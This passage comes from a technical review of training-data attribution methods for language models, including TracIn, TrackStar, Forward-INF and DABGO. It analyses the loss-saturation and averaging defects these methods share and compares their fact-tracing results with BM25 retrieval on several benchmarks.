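In both rows, TracIn did better with checkpoints from the stage in which the model did *not* learn the facts. Comparing the two rows is risky because the facts learned during pretraining have about 2.5 times as many proponents, but each row uses the same queries under two sets of checkpoints. The paper doesn't explain the pattern. Saturation may still contribute, but the simple saturation explanation predicts the wrong result for the facts learned during pretraining.

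Another reason to doubt the saturation explanation is that this version of TracIn already uses cosine similarity, which cancels any shrinkage that affects the whole gradient equally. Saturation can therefore matter only if it changes the gradient's direction or shrinks the gradients of some tokens in a document more than others.

### How cross-entropy suppresses the tokens a model knows best

Yu and colleagues show that the usual loss, $L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p$ (called cross-entropy), does shrink some tokens more than others. The negative log-odds instead uses the ratio of the correct token's probability $p$ to the probability of everything else:

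$$L_{\text{nlo}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-\log p+\log(1-p).$$

Differentiate both with respect to $p$:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{CE}}}{dp}=-\frac1p,\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{nlo}}}{dp}=-\frac1p-\frac1{1-p}=-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The first derivative is $(1-p)$ times the second. By the chain rule, both parameter gradients are these derivatives multiplied by the same vector $\nabla p$, so

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{nlo}}.$$

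The two gradients for a token point in the same direction and differ only by the factor $1-p$, which goes to zero as the model becomes confident.

The log-odds gradient with respect to the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, doesn't vanish as the model becomes more confident. Its value is −1 for the correct token and, for every other token, that token's share of the remaining probability. These shares add up to 1, so the gradient's length is always between 1 and $\sqrt2$. The length of the full parameter gradient has no such guaranteed minimum, because it also depends on how the parameters affect the logits.

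Suppose a document contains the answer, which the model now predicts with $p=0.99$, and an incidental word that it predicts with $p=0.30$. Cross-entropy multiplies the answer's gradient by 0.01 and the incidental word's by 0.70, so the incidental word gets 70 times the weight. If the dot product of each token's log-odds gradient with the query's gradient is 5 for the answer and 0.2 for the incidental word, the contributions are as follows:

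| Invented token | Probability | Contribution under log-odds | Contribution under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.99 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Incidental word | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Under cross-entropy, most of this document's score comes from the word that has nothing to do with the fact.

Normalising the document's gradient doesn't fix this, because it multiplies the whole sum by a single number, and the incidental word still counts for almost three times as much as the answer. Changing only the loss on the query doesn't help either. When the answer is a single token, this multiplies every document's score at a checkpoint by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The change has to apply to each token of the training document.

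Cross-entropy gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. This is right for a given checkpoint, because training uses cross-entropy and those tokens would change the model very little. But fact tracing is usually meant to find what the model learned from a document over the whole of training, and the final model may be confident about a token because it learned that token well from the document.

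The log-odds also restores the weight of tokens that the model predicts confidently for other reasons, such as punctuation. These tokens matter less if their gradients have little in common with the query's, but some need special treatment. For their FTRACE-TREx experiments, Yu and colleagues left out the formatting markers, which surrounded every answer and which the model predicted almost perfectly.

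### How averaging dilutes the evidence

The second defect comes from combining token scores into a document score. The standard document loss is an average over tokens, so its gradient is also an average, and hundreds of other tokens can dilute the contribution of a few useful ones.

In this invented example, useful tokens score 1 and all others score 0. The fact document has 10 useful tokens, while a short distractor that resembles the query has one.

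| Document | Length in tokens | Useful tokens | Average score | Sum | Average of the ten highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact | 240 | 10 | 0.04 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Distractor | 12 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.1 |

Averaging over all tokens ranks the distractor first. Averaging only the ten highest token scores, as Yu and colleagues propose, ranks the fact document first, with ten times the distractor's score. Adding up the scores also ranks it first, because the error in this example comes entirely from dividing by length.

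### Testing both defects on invented facts

To test these explanations, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on facts that couldn't have appeared in its earlier training. They varied the number of documents per fact, the number of facts and whether distractors were present.

In the first task, Function Bindings, each fact is that an invented function always returns the same value. For example, f7 returns v7 for any whole number, and both names are new tokens in the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 50 documents about each function, in styles such as tutorials, cheat sheets and test code, averaging about 240 to 270 tokens each. The query is "The output of f7(67) is". None of these documents contains the phrase "the output of" or uses a number from 1 to 100 as an input.

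A second version of this task adds one distractor, about 12 tokens long, for every fact document. Each distractor copies the format of the query and ends in the right answer, but names a different function, as in "The output of g7(67) is v7".

In the second task, Rule Routings, each fact is a rule for sorting everyday objects into one of two queues, Cedar and Birch. For example, luggage might go to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise, regardless of its other properties. Each document states the rule and lists eight worked examples. The query describes an item with an unseen combination of properties, using a noun that appears in none of the documents.

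The main experiments use 50 facts and 200 queries. The measure is recall@N, where N is the number of documents about a fact, so a perfect method scores 1. Averaged over different values of N, BM25 scores 1.00 on Function Bindings, 0.96 with distractors and 1.00 on Rule Routings.

| Score for a document | Dot product, functions | EK-FAC, functions | Dot product, with distractors | EK-FAC, with distractors | Dot product, rules | EK-FAC, rules |
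|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average (as published) | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy, sum | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Cross-entropy, top ten tokens | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Log-odds, average | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Log-odds, sum | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Log-odds, top ten tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

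On Function Bindings without distractors, changing the loss raised the gradient dot product's recall from 0.07 to 0.99. Keeping cross-entropy and selecting the top ten tokens raised it to only 0.12. The loss therefore accounted for nearly all of this method's poor recall. Cosine normalisation, which mattered so much on FTRACE-TREx, made almost no difference here. Under cross-entropy, recall was 0.08 with it and 0.07 without it.

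Yu and colleagues present dilution as the main reason gradient methods fail, but their results support this more clearly for EK-FAC than for the dot product. With the original loss, EK-FAC rose from 0.59 to 0.89 when it used only the top ten tokens. Differences in document length can't explain that gain, because the fact documents are all similar in length and the sum does no better than the average.

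With distractors, the dot product under log-odds scored 0.05 when it averaged the token values and 0.85 when it summed them. The two methods differ only in whether they divide by document length. Summing therefore achieves most of the improvement, though using the top ten tokens is still better.

The token scores also changed as the derivation predicts. For the gradient dot product on Function Bindings without distractors, the answer token appeared among a document's ten highest-scoring positions 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as chance when the loss was cross-entropy, and 5 to 11 times as often as chance when it was log-odds. In one Rule Routings example, switching to log-odds moved a correct document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12.

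TRAK has the same problem. It already uses the gradient of the log-odds, but the factor $1-p_d$ in its score brings back the penalty on documents that the model predicts confidently. In the version with distractors, this factor was about 0.007 to 0.009 for the fact documents, which the model had practically memorised, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors. It therefore weighted distractors roughly 20 to 30 times more heavily than fact documents, and TRAK's recall was close to zero.

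The two changes aren't enough for every method. TrackStar, a later method that scales every document's gradient to the same length, used both and still reached only 0.13 with distractors.

### Can causation excuse the low scores?

The model could have learned f7's value only from the documents about f7. Defenders of gradient methods therefore can't argue that the labels miss the real causes here, as they can with FTRACE-TREx.

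The distractors are a slightly harder case, because they might teach the model something useful about the query's format. Yu and colleagues in effect ran a removal test by training models on the same fact documents without the distractors. These models did better, answering every query correctly when there were at least five documents per function, compared with 78% to 99% for the models trained with distractors. A method that ranks distractors above the documents about f7 isn't finding the source of the answer.

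A better reply is that the documents are redundant. When 50 documents say that f7 returns v7, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the effect of removing a single example is likely to miss the combined effect of a group, and that it depends heavily on randomness in retraining. A method that perfectly measured the effect of removing each document might well rank the 50 almost at random.

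Here is recall on Function Bindings by the number of documents per function:

| Method | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, as published | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
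| Gradient dot product, both changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In the first column, each function has only one document, so redundancy can't explain the low score. The published dot product finds that document 1% of the time, while a random ranking would find it 2% of the time.

This doesn't fully explain the low scores at 50 documents either. The gradient formulas estimate the effect of a small step on the document, or of a small change in its weight. They don't simulate removing the document and retraining, so they involve no randomness from retraining. Each of the 50 documents may have only a small effect by this measure, but a document about another function should have an even smaller one. The last row shows that a gradient method can find all 50.

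Redundancy seems to make the task harder for EK-FAC and TRAK as published, but its effect can't be isolated from the table because models also saw each document less often when there were more documents. Each model trained for about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times with one document per function and only 4 times with 50. Part of TRAK's decline also comes from compressing the gradients. With 50 documents per function, its recall was 0.07 when gradients were compressed to the usual size and 0.51 when the compressed gradients were about 30 times larger.

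The number of facts can matter too. With ten documents per function, EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when Yu and colleagues doubled the number of functions from 50 to 100. When they varied the documents per function from 1 to 50, recall never fell below 0.37. They nevertheless conclude that the number of facts has much less effect than redundancy or distractors. After both changes to the score, recall was 1.00 whether there were 50 or 100 functions.

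The gradient methods also used only some of the parameters that fine-tuning changed. They scored the small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) but not the vectors for the invented tokens. On FTRACE-TREx, TracIn got its best results from the table of token vectors. Including these vectors in CATT might have raised the published scores, since the gradients of a query about f7 and a document about f7 would then overlap on the vector for f7.

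### What makes CATT easy for BM25

BM25's near-perfect scores show that the documents contained enough information to identify them, which the published gradient methods failed to extract. The scores don't show that BM25 would do so well on ordinary text. The name f7 appears in the query and in all the documents about f7, and nowhere else, so it is an ideal search term, unlike "Curie", which also appears in pages about Irène Curie. On Rule Routings, each rule has its own set of property words, and the query repeats them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for datasets in which shared words are a less reliable clue.

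The corrected gradient methods get similar help from the answer. Each function has its own value, so without distractors, a search for v7 alone would also find every document about f7. The log-odds loss emphasizes the answer token. Distractors contain the answer only once, whereas a fact document repeats it across several examples. Averaging the ten highest token scores may therefore partly count how often the answer appears, which BM25 also measures.

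This would explain why the changes help much less on Rule Routings. Every document in that task contains both "Cedar" and "Birch", so the answer doesn't identify the rule. The dot product still reached only 0.31 and EK-FAC 0.55.

Poor learning can't be the main reason for the low recall, because recall was lower when the models knew the rules better. With five documents per rule, the models answered 76% of test questions correctly, and the corrected EK-FAC had a recall of 0.87. With 50 documents per rule, they answered 96% correctly, and its recall was 0.41. Poor learning may still explain some of the misses, since some models hadn't learned the rules very well, and a gradient method can hardly trace an answer to a document if the model guessed between two queues.

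### Do the corrections carry over to real text?

All the answers in CATT are single tokens, but real answers are often several tokens long. A method must then combine the gradients of tokens that the model predicts with different degrees of confidence. The user must also choose how many tokens to keep, and without labels would have no easy way to tell which number was right. Recall on Function Bindings was high for a range of small numbers, but Rule Routings needed more than ten.

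CATT probably exaggerates saturation as well. The models were trained on each document between 4 and 200 times, which made them very confident about its contents and damaged much of their earlier knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, one of the models trained on functions scored 31.5%, compared with 49.5% for the original. A model trained on most of its text only a few times should have fewer tokens at $p=0.99$, which leaves less for the log-odds loss to correct.

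Changing the loss still helped on real sentences. In the removal test on FTRACE-TREx, deleting any gradient method's selection harmed the model more when the method used the new loss, while keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference. EK-FAC's largest selection still contained far fewer of the annotated proponents than BM25's, but faulty gradients may not explain all of that gap, because deleting the proponents themselves harmed the model so little.

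## Have later gradient methods caught up with BM25?

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, a gradient method that can search all the text a language model trained on. The passages it retrieves state the relevant fact much more often than those retrieved by earlier gradient methods, but still much less often than BM25's. Training the model for one more step on a passage from TrackStar raises the probability of the answer more than training it on one from BM25. However, that test favours gradient methods because it measures almost exactly what they compute.

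### How TrackStar scores a passage

The score is the cosine between two corrected gradients, one for the training passage and one for the query:

$$\text{TrackStar}(d,q)=\frac{G(d)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(d)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert},\qquad G(x)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(x)}{\sqrt V}.$$

TrackStar computes the loss gradient $\nabla L(x)$ over every token of a training passage, but only over the answer tokens of a query. It takes this gradient with respect to all of the model's parameters except the token embeddings, so it lacks the form of word matching that helped TracIn.

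$V$ is Adafactor's running average of each parameter's squared gradient, as in the rescaled version of TracIn. TrackStar divides both gradients by $\sqrt V$, so each term of their dot product is divided by $V$, whereas a real Adafactor step divides each term only by $\sqrt V$.

$P$ is a random projection that compresses the gradient. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing a full gradient for each of 365 million passages would take more than ten exabytes. Chang and colleagues group the layers into eight blocks and treat the attention and feed-forward parts of each block separately, which gives 16 gradient matrices. They multiply each matrix by one random matrix on the left and another on the right, reducing it to 64 × 64 numbers, or 65,536 across all 16. The projection roughly preserves dot products, though stronger compression adds more noise. The compressed gradients for all the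 passages fill 87 terabytes, and the researchers compute them once and reuse them for every query.

$R$ approximates the Hessian. TRAK computes a similar matrix from training documents alone. When Chang and colleagues did the same, passages that merely resembled the prompt's template still ranked too high. Wording such as "is located in the following country:" is probably rare in the training data, so a matrix based on that data does little to reduce its weight. They therefore added a matrix computed from the queries:

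$$R=\lambda R_{\text{queries}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{training}}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is set to 0.90 or 0.99, depending on the collection, so that the queries reduce the weight of roughly 1,000 of the 65,536 directions.

Suppose a query's compressed gradient is $(10,1)$, where the first number comes from the template and the second from the fact. A passage that only copies the template has gradient $(5,0)$, and one that states the fact has $(1,2)$. Their cosines with the query are 0.995 and 0.53, so the template copy ranks first. If $R$ is 400 in the template direction and 1 in the fact direction, $R^{-1/2}$ multiplies the first number by 0.05 and leaves the second unchanged. The cosines become 0.45 and 0.91, so the passage that states the fact ranks first.

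This correction needs a set of similar queries. Someone with only one query would have to base it on the training data alone or find other examples of what to ignore.

### A search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences

Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on C4, a collection of text from web pages. They trained each model on all 160 billion tokens of C4 twice. In the first experiment, the methods searched 19.6 million sentences from the T-REx dataset for 5,415 facts, with queries such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". Each fact has 2.5 proponents on average.

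The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Here recall@10 is the share of queries with at least one proponent in the top ten, a more lenient measure than the share of proponents found. The last column shows the result of the one-step training test described below.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.41 |
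| Gecko text embeddings | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.31 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.02 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| + unit normalisation | 0.266 | 0.358 | 0.65 |
| + unit normalisation, Hessian from training data | 0.290 | 0.399 | 0.85 |
| + unit normalisation, optimiser correction | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.71 |
| + all three | 0.295 | 0.406 | 0.87 |
| TrackStar (all three, with the mixed Hessian) | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90 |
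| Annotated proponents | – | – | 0.52 |

TrackStar has the highest MRR of any gradient method here, but it is 0.227 behind BM25. With this many queries, the standard error of an MRR can't exceed about 0.007, so the gap isn't chance. Gecko, a search model that compares texts by meaning and doesn't use the model under study, does slightly better than BM25, so the gradient methods trail two different kinds of ordinary search.

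Some of BM25's lead may come from the labels. If an article's opening section states a fact, the benchmark counts as correct any sentence in that section that contains both names in the fact. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this rule slightly favours word matching, but found that too many correct sentences went unlabeled without it. BM25 kept its lead when they reworded the prompt templates, for example replacing "was born in the city of:" with "The birthplace of … is". Its MRR rose from 0.592 to 0.603, while TrackStar's fell from 0.365 to 0.299.

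Saturation of the query's gradient doesn't explain much of the gap either. The gradient should be larger on facts the model got wrong, but TrackStar's MRR was only slightly higher on those facts (0.379) than on facts the model answered correctly (0.358). Both scores are far below BM25's.

TRAK's results confirm that a small candidate set can mislead. When Chang and colleagues repeated the earlier setup, with about 300 distractors per query, TRAK had an MRR of 0.401, close to what its inventors had reported. In the full search, it almost never found a proponent.

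### What each correction adds

Unit normalisation makes the largest difference, raising the MRR from 0.064 to 0.266, about two thirds of TrackStar's total gain over the plain dot product. The optimiser correction and the Hessian from training data each add a little more, but using both is no better than using one. This makes sense because both reduce the weight of directions in which gradients are usually large. Mixing in the queries' Hessian then adds 0.07.

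In slides for a 2025 conference, Chang and colleagues match these rows to earlier methods. The version with unit normalisation and the optimiser correction corresponds to both LESS and TracIn as Akyürek and colleagues used it. By that match, TrackStar improved on the 2022 method by 0.065, while the gap to BM25 was 0.292. The match isn't exact, because the best version of TracIn in 2022 used only the table of token vectors, which TrackStar leaves out. Nobody has reported how TrackStar would perform with that table included.

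Compression may also limit TrackStar's scores. For the two smaller models, the scores had almost stopped improving by 65,536 numbers per gradient. For the largest model, they were still rising at that size, but memory limits kept Chang and colleagues from going further. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that, on a small GPT-2 model, larger projections better predicted how models behave when retrained on part of the data. They make larger projections practical by replacing each compressed gradient matrix with the product of two thin ones, which take less storage.

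A comparison involving TRAK seems to conflict with the case for the log-odds loss. TRAK's score includes a factor of $1-p$, averaged over each document's tokens, which varied only between 0.6 and 1.0 in this experiment and had little effect. When Chang and colleagues instead multiplied each token's gradient by its own $1-p$, which turns TRAK's log-odds gradients back into cross-entropy gradients, the MRR rose from 0.001 to 0.122. Cross-entropy therefore did much better than log-odds here, but much worse on the invented facts of Yu and colleagues.

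A likely reason is that the models in the invented-facts experiments had almost memorised their documents, so the tokens they predicted confidently included the answers. In ordinary text, many confidently predicted tokens are the ends of common words and phrases, and the log-odds loss gives them full weight. The comparison also used a score without unit normalisation, and normalising it might have reduced the harm.

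Chang and colleagues tried log-odds gradients within TrackStar's framework and got an MRR of 0.293, compared with 0.295 for the usual loss. But they again applied $1-p$ to each token, which should make the two versions nearly identical, so their test doesn't show whether TrackStar would benefit from the uncorrected log-odds. Yu and colleagues did get large gains on the invented functions by combining that loss with the top ten tokens. TrackStar as published recalled less than 35% of the right documents on those functions.

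### One more training step

MRR measures only how well a method finds statements of the fact. To measure influence, Chang and colleagues train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, keeping the pretraining settings. They record how much the probability of the correct answer changes, then average over the ten highest-ranked passages and all the queries to get what they call the tail-patch score. If the probability of "Warsaw" rose from 30% to 30.9%, for example, the passage would score 0.9.

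TrackStar's passages raised the probability by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.41 for BM25's and 0.52 for the annotated proponents. The top passage alone for each query raised it by 1.90, 0.81 and 0.89 points respectively. TrackStar also led under both alternative sets of prompts. So the sentences that most affect the model are often not the ones labeled as stating the fact, which agrees with the removal tests on smaller models.

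This test measures the effect of a real training step rather than an approximation, and it is feasible for a large model, whereas retraining without the selected passages would take far too much compute. But the test is inherently connected to gradient scores. By the derivation of TracIn, a small gradient descent step on a passage lowers the query's loss roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. Since gradient methods therefore estimate the test's outcome, and BM25 is designed only to find relevant text, it would be surprising if a good gradient method did not win.

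The plain dot product should match the test most closely, yet it scored only 0.35 and lost to BM25. Chang and colleagues point out that unit normalisation and the mixed Hessian should, in theory, hurt on this test, because they lower the rank of passages that change the model a lot in general. They conclude that these corrections mostly remove noise, since both helped. The optimiser, Adafactor, may also contribute. It limits the size of an update, so a passage with a gradient 100 times as long doesn't move the model 100 times as far.

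The test also measures what a passage would do to the finished model, which can differ from what it did during training. A passage that taught the model Curie's birthplace early on may have little effect on it now, while another could raise the probability of "Warsaw" even though the model learned the answer elsewhere. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples that have influenced a model most aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. The distinction is especially important in the Wikipedia experiment because the candidate sentences didn't come from the model's training set.

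A step on one passage also doesn't reproduce the conditions of training, where each passage shared its step with more than a thousand others. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) comes closer by training on the 128 highest-ranked examples together, the same batch size used to pretrain its model. That still doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never seen those examples.

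Finally, the tail-patch score tracks only the correct answer to one query. A passage that made the model more likely to answer "English" to any question about language would score well on every query with that answer. Yu and colleagues checked for this kind of side effect in their removal test by measuring accuracy on other facts, but the tail-patch score includes no such check.

### A search of everything the model read

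In the second experiment, the methods search all 365 million passages of C4. The model actually trained on these passages, so the results bear more directly on where its answers came from. Nobody has labeled the passages, so Chang and colleagues scored them with an 11-billion-parameter language model trained to judge whether one text supports another. This second model scores how well each three-sentence window of a passage supports the fact. A passage counts as a proponent if its best window scores at least 0.5.

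To check the judge, the researchers read 100 passages it had accepted and 100 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. The judge was wrong about 13% of the accepted passages and 11% of the rejected ones. Just over half of the mistakes were borderline cases, in which the passage implied the fact without strictly stating it.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 | Rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
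|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.83 |
| Gecko text embeddings | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | 2.11 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 0.393 | 1.95 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

(Both of the simpler gradient methods here include the optimiser correction.)

TrackStar's top ten included at least one passage supporting the fact for 51.5% of queries, compared with 84.5% for BM25. TrackStar's result is still impressive for a search of 365 million passages using compressed gradients. On the one-step test, TrackStar scored about 2.5 times as high as BM25. Gradient cosine, which also normalises gradients to unit length, did nearly as well, so most of this advantage comes from normalisation. Without normalisation, the method tended to return long, irrelevant passages because their gradients are large.

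The share of TrackStar's top ten passages that support the fact depends on how common the fact is. For facts whose two names occur together in 100 to 1,000 passages, the share is close to 40%. If the judge's error rates apply to these passages, its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, and the true share would be about 41%. Roughly another 40% of the top ten match at least part of one of the names but don't support the fact.

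These partial matches are often passages about someone else who shares part of the person's name. For the query about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, with the answer "Addis Ababa", TrackStar's top result is a biography of Professor Alemayehu Mariam. Its second is a comment on an Alemayehu Eshete song that has "Addis Ababa" in its title. A model that knew nothing about Shumye could guess an Ethiopian city from his first name, and passages like these could have taught it that association. Across all queries, 62% of the top ten passages contain at least part of the answer's name, and training on them may also make the model more likely to produce that answer in general.

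Other retrieved passages support the answer indirectly. The top passage for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema says he was born in Amsterdam, from which a model could infer that he spoke Dutch. For "Disneyland is named after", TrackStar returned a passage saying that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which illustrates the relation but has nothing to do with Disney.

Some passages seem to be plain errors. The top result for the city where Cadillac was founded is an announcement for a comedy podcast. Chang and colleagues say such cases are relatively rare and often involve long or repetitive text, where many weakly related sentences add up to a high score. When Yu and colleagues averaged over tokens, the problem was short distractors that ranked too high. The problem is different here because TrackStar sums over the passage before normalising.

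The share of supporting passages falls again for facts with 10,000 or more matching passages. Saturation could be one reason, since the model probably learned these facts early. But some facts in this group are defective, such as one about which country "City" is in, so the fall is weak evidence for saturation.

Chang and colleagues also traced the model's 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supports the model's answer. Many of these answers were acceptable, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, whom the dataset lists only as a comedian. Partial matches were much more common for the rest, as one would expect if the model was guessing from names and other associations.

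These examples plausibly explain TrackStar's low MRR, but they don't show how much the model learned from each kind of passage. The tail-patch score is an average over all ten passages, so a few with large effects could account for most of it. Scoring partial matches and full statements separately would help, as would retraining a smaller model without the partial matches.

### Does influence move closer to stated support in larger models?

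TrackStar's MRR on the Wikipedia sentences rose as model size increased from 154 million to 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained on more text. Chang and colleagues infer that better models learn facts more from passages that state them, which makes the passages that influence a model more like those that support its answers.

The larger models knew more of the answers, but that probably doesn't explain the increase. All three models answered from the same set of facts, with accuracies of 16.3%, 28.0% and 32.4% on the full dataset, and TrackStar did slightly worse on facts the 8-billion-parameter model got right.

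It is harder to rule out that larger models' gradients are just better for searching. A model that represents people and places more precisely should produce gradients that distinguish them more precisely, which would raise the MRR even if the model learned facts from the same mixture of passages as a smaller one. It would be better evidence that different passages influence larger models if the annotated proponents' one-step score rose with model size relative to that of TrackStar's passages. Chang and colleagues don't report that comparison across sizes. At 8 billion parameters, the proponents still had a little over half the effect of TrackStar's passages.

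The trend also comes from three models with the same design and training data, and the largest is small by current standards. The trend makes it plausible that TrackStar would get closer to BM25 on a larger model, but gives no basis for predicting whether or when it would catch up.

### Updating the model on the query

Another group of methods reverses the calculation. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (Ko, Kang et al., 2024) proposes that if training on a document would strongly affect a query, training on the query would also strongly affect the document. The method therefore updates the model once for the query, then checks which training documents the model predicts differently.

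The influence function explains why this could work. The Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the two texts leaves the score unchanged:

$$\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d)=\nabla L(d)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(q).$$

The symmetry isn't guaranteed for larger changes to a model, so Ko and colleagues tested it on image classifiers. With a simple linear classifier and single examples, the influences in the two directions had a correlation of at least 0.967. With a small neural network and groups of examples, the correlation was between 0.855 and 0.975. They mislabeled many of the images to make the group effects easier to detect. They didn't run the same test on a language model.

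Their method, Forward-INF, takes a few steps that *increase* the loss on the query, so that the model partly unlearns it. It then scores each training document by how much its own loss rises. For one small step of size $\alpha$, this rise is

$$L(d,\theta+\alpha\nabla L(q))-L(d,\theta)\approx\alpha\,\nabla L(d)\cdot\nabla L(q),$$

which is the same dot product as TracIn's at a single checkpoint. The difference is in cost. Forward-INF only has to run the model on each document and read off the loss, which takes much less time and memory than computing a gradient.

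Steps that raise the loss are meant to help with saturation by moving the model to a point where the query's gradient is larger. But Ko and colleagues found that steps in either direction worked about equally well in their experiments.

Forward-INF and TracIn were compared on FTRACE-TREx with an mT5 model, using three samples of 100 queries and a time limit for each method. With 15,000 candidates, Forward-INF had an MRR of 0.210 and TracIn 0.166. Forward-INF processed more than four times as many items per minute, and the researchers attribute its lead to TracIn not getting through enough of the candidates. The result is therefore better evidence that Forward-INF is fast than that it ranks documents more accurately. On a paraphrased version of the task, Forward-INF led by only 0.016 in MRR, and the two methods tied on precision.

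Ko and colleagues don't give a score for BM25, but its MRR has been close to 0.77 on several samples of this benchmark's queries, so it would probably have been far above 0.210. Instead, they compare the top three results for one query and argue that BM25 can't explain a model's mistakes because it doesn't use the model. In their example, Forward-INF's first result has the right answer, "France", in a sentence about something else, which they suggest caused the model's mistake. But TracIn also tended to return sentences with the right answer and the wrong subject, and Akyürek and colleagues concluded that most of those were retrieval errors. Without retraining the model, one example can't show whether the sentence caused the mistake or was itself a retrieval error.

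*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also estimates influence by raising the loss, but in the original direction, from training data to test data. It makes the model unlearn a whole training dataset and measures how much worse the model does on test data. This can compare datasets, but it isn't designed to find the sentence behind an answer.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* extends the reversed approach from single-word answers to whole generated sentences. The method, DABGO, trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to raise the loss on the generated sentence and the other to lower it. Each step gives less weight to parameters that matter for much of the training data, which serves a similar purpose to the inverse Hessian. A training passage's score is the absolute difference between its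 losses under the two copies.

This study compares its method with BM25, using a version of the one-step test. The researchers train a small GPT-2-style model for one step on the top $k$ passages together and measure how much the sentence's probability changes in either direction, as a percentage of its original value. The models were trained on either Wikipedia summaries or literary texts from Project Gutenberg.

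| Method | Wikipedia, k = 1 | Wikipedia, k = 3 | Wikipedia, k = 20 | Gutenberg, k = 1 | Gutenberg, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 90.8 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 55.6 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 101.2 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

On Wikipedia, BM25 was better than DABGO at finding the single most influential passage, but DABGO did better with three or more passages. DABGO's lead at $k=20$ is modest, and the Wikipedia results come from only 25 generated sentences, with no error bars. On literary text, DABGO did much better than BM25. This is unsurprising because a passage can resemble the output in style or kind of scene without sharing its rarer words.

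The measure suits DABGO better than it suits fact tracing, because both the measure and DABGO's own score ignore whether a passage makes the sentence more or less likely. A user looking for the source of a statement would want only passages that support it. When the literary model was retrained without each method's top passages, removing DABGO's raised the loss most. This is better evidence of influence, but the test covered only a handful of generated passages and none of the factual ones.

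TrackStar's results here are hard to reconcile with those of Chang and colleagues. In the new study, it was barely better than random on Wikipedia and far behind BM25, but it scored twice as high as BM25 on Chang and colleagues' one-step test. The new study left out the Hessian computed from queries. This can't be the main reason, because TrackStar without it scored 0.87 to BM25's 0.41 in the original experiment. The much smaller model, the use of whole sentences as queries or a difference in implementation could each have contributed. Until someone tests these separately, it isn't clear how far TrackStar's advantage in influence extends beyond short factual answers.

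DABGO is also hard to scale to many queries. Both altered copies of the model depend on the query, so each new query requires two full passes over the training data. Tracing the 5,415 facts in TrackStar's experiment would take 10,830 passes over C4, whereas training the model took two. TrackStar needs one pass to compute its gradients and can then search them for any number of queries.

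## Does it help to shortlist by word overlap and then rerank?

BM25 takes seconds and gradient methods take hours, so one compromise is to shortlist candidates with BM25 and compute gradients only for those. When a language model does the reranking, this two-stage search finds more of the documents that state a fact. There is much less evidence that reranking with gradients improves on BM25's order, and many of the documents that influenced the model may never reach the shortlist.

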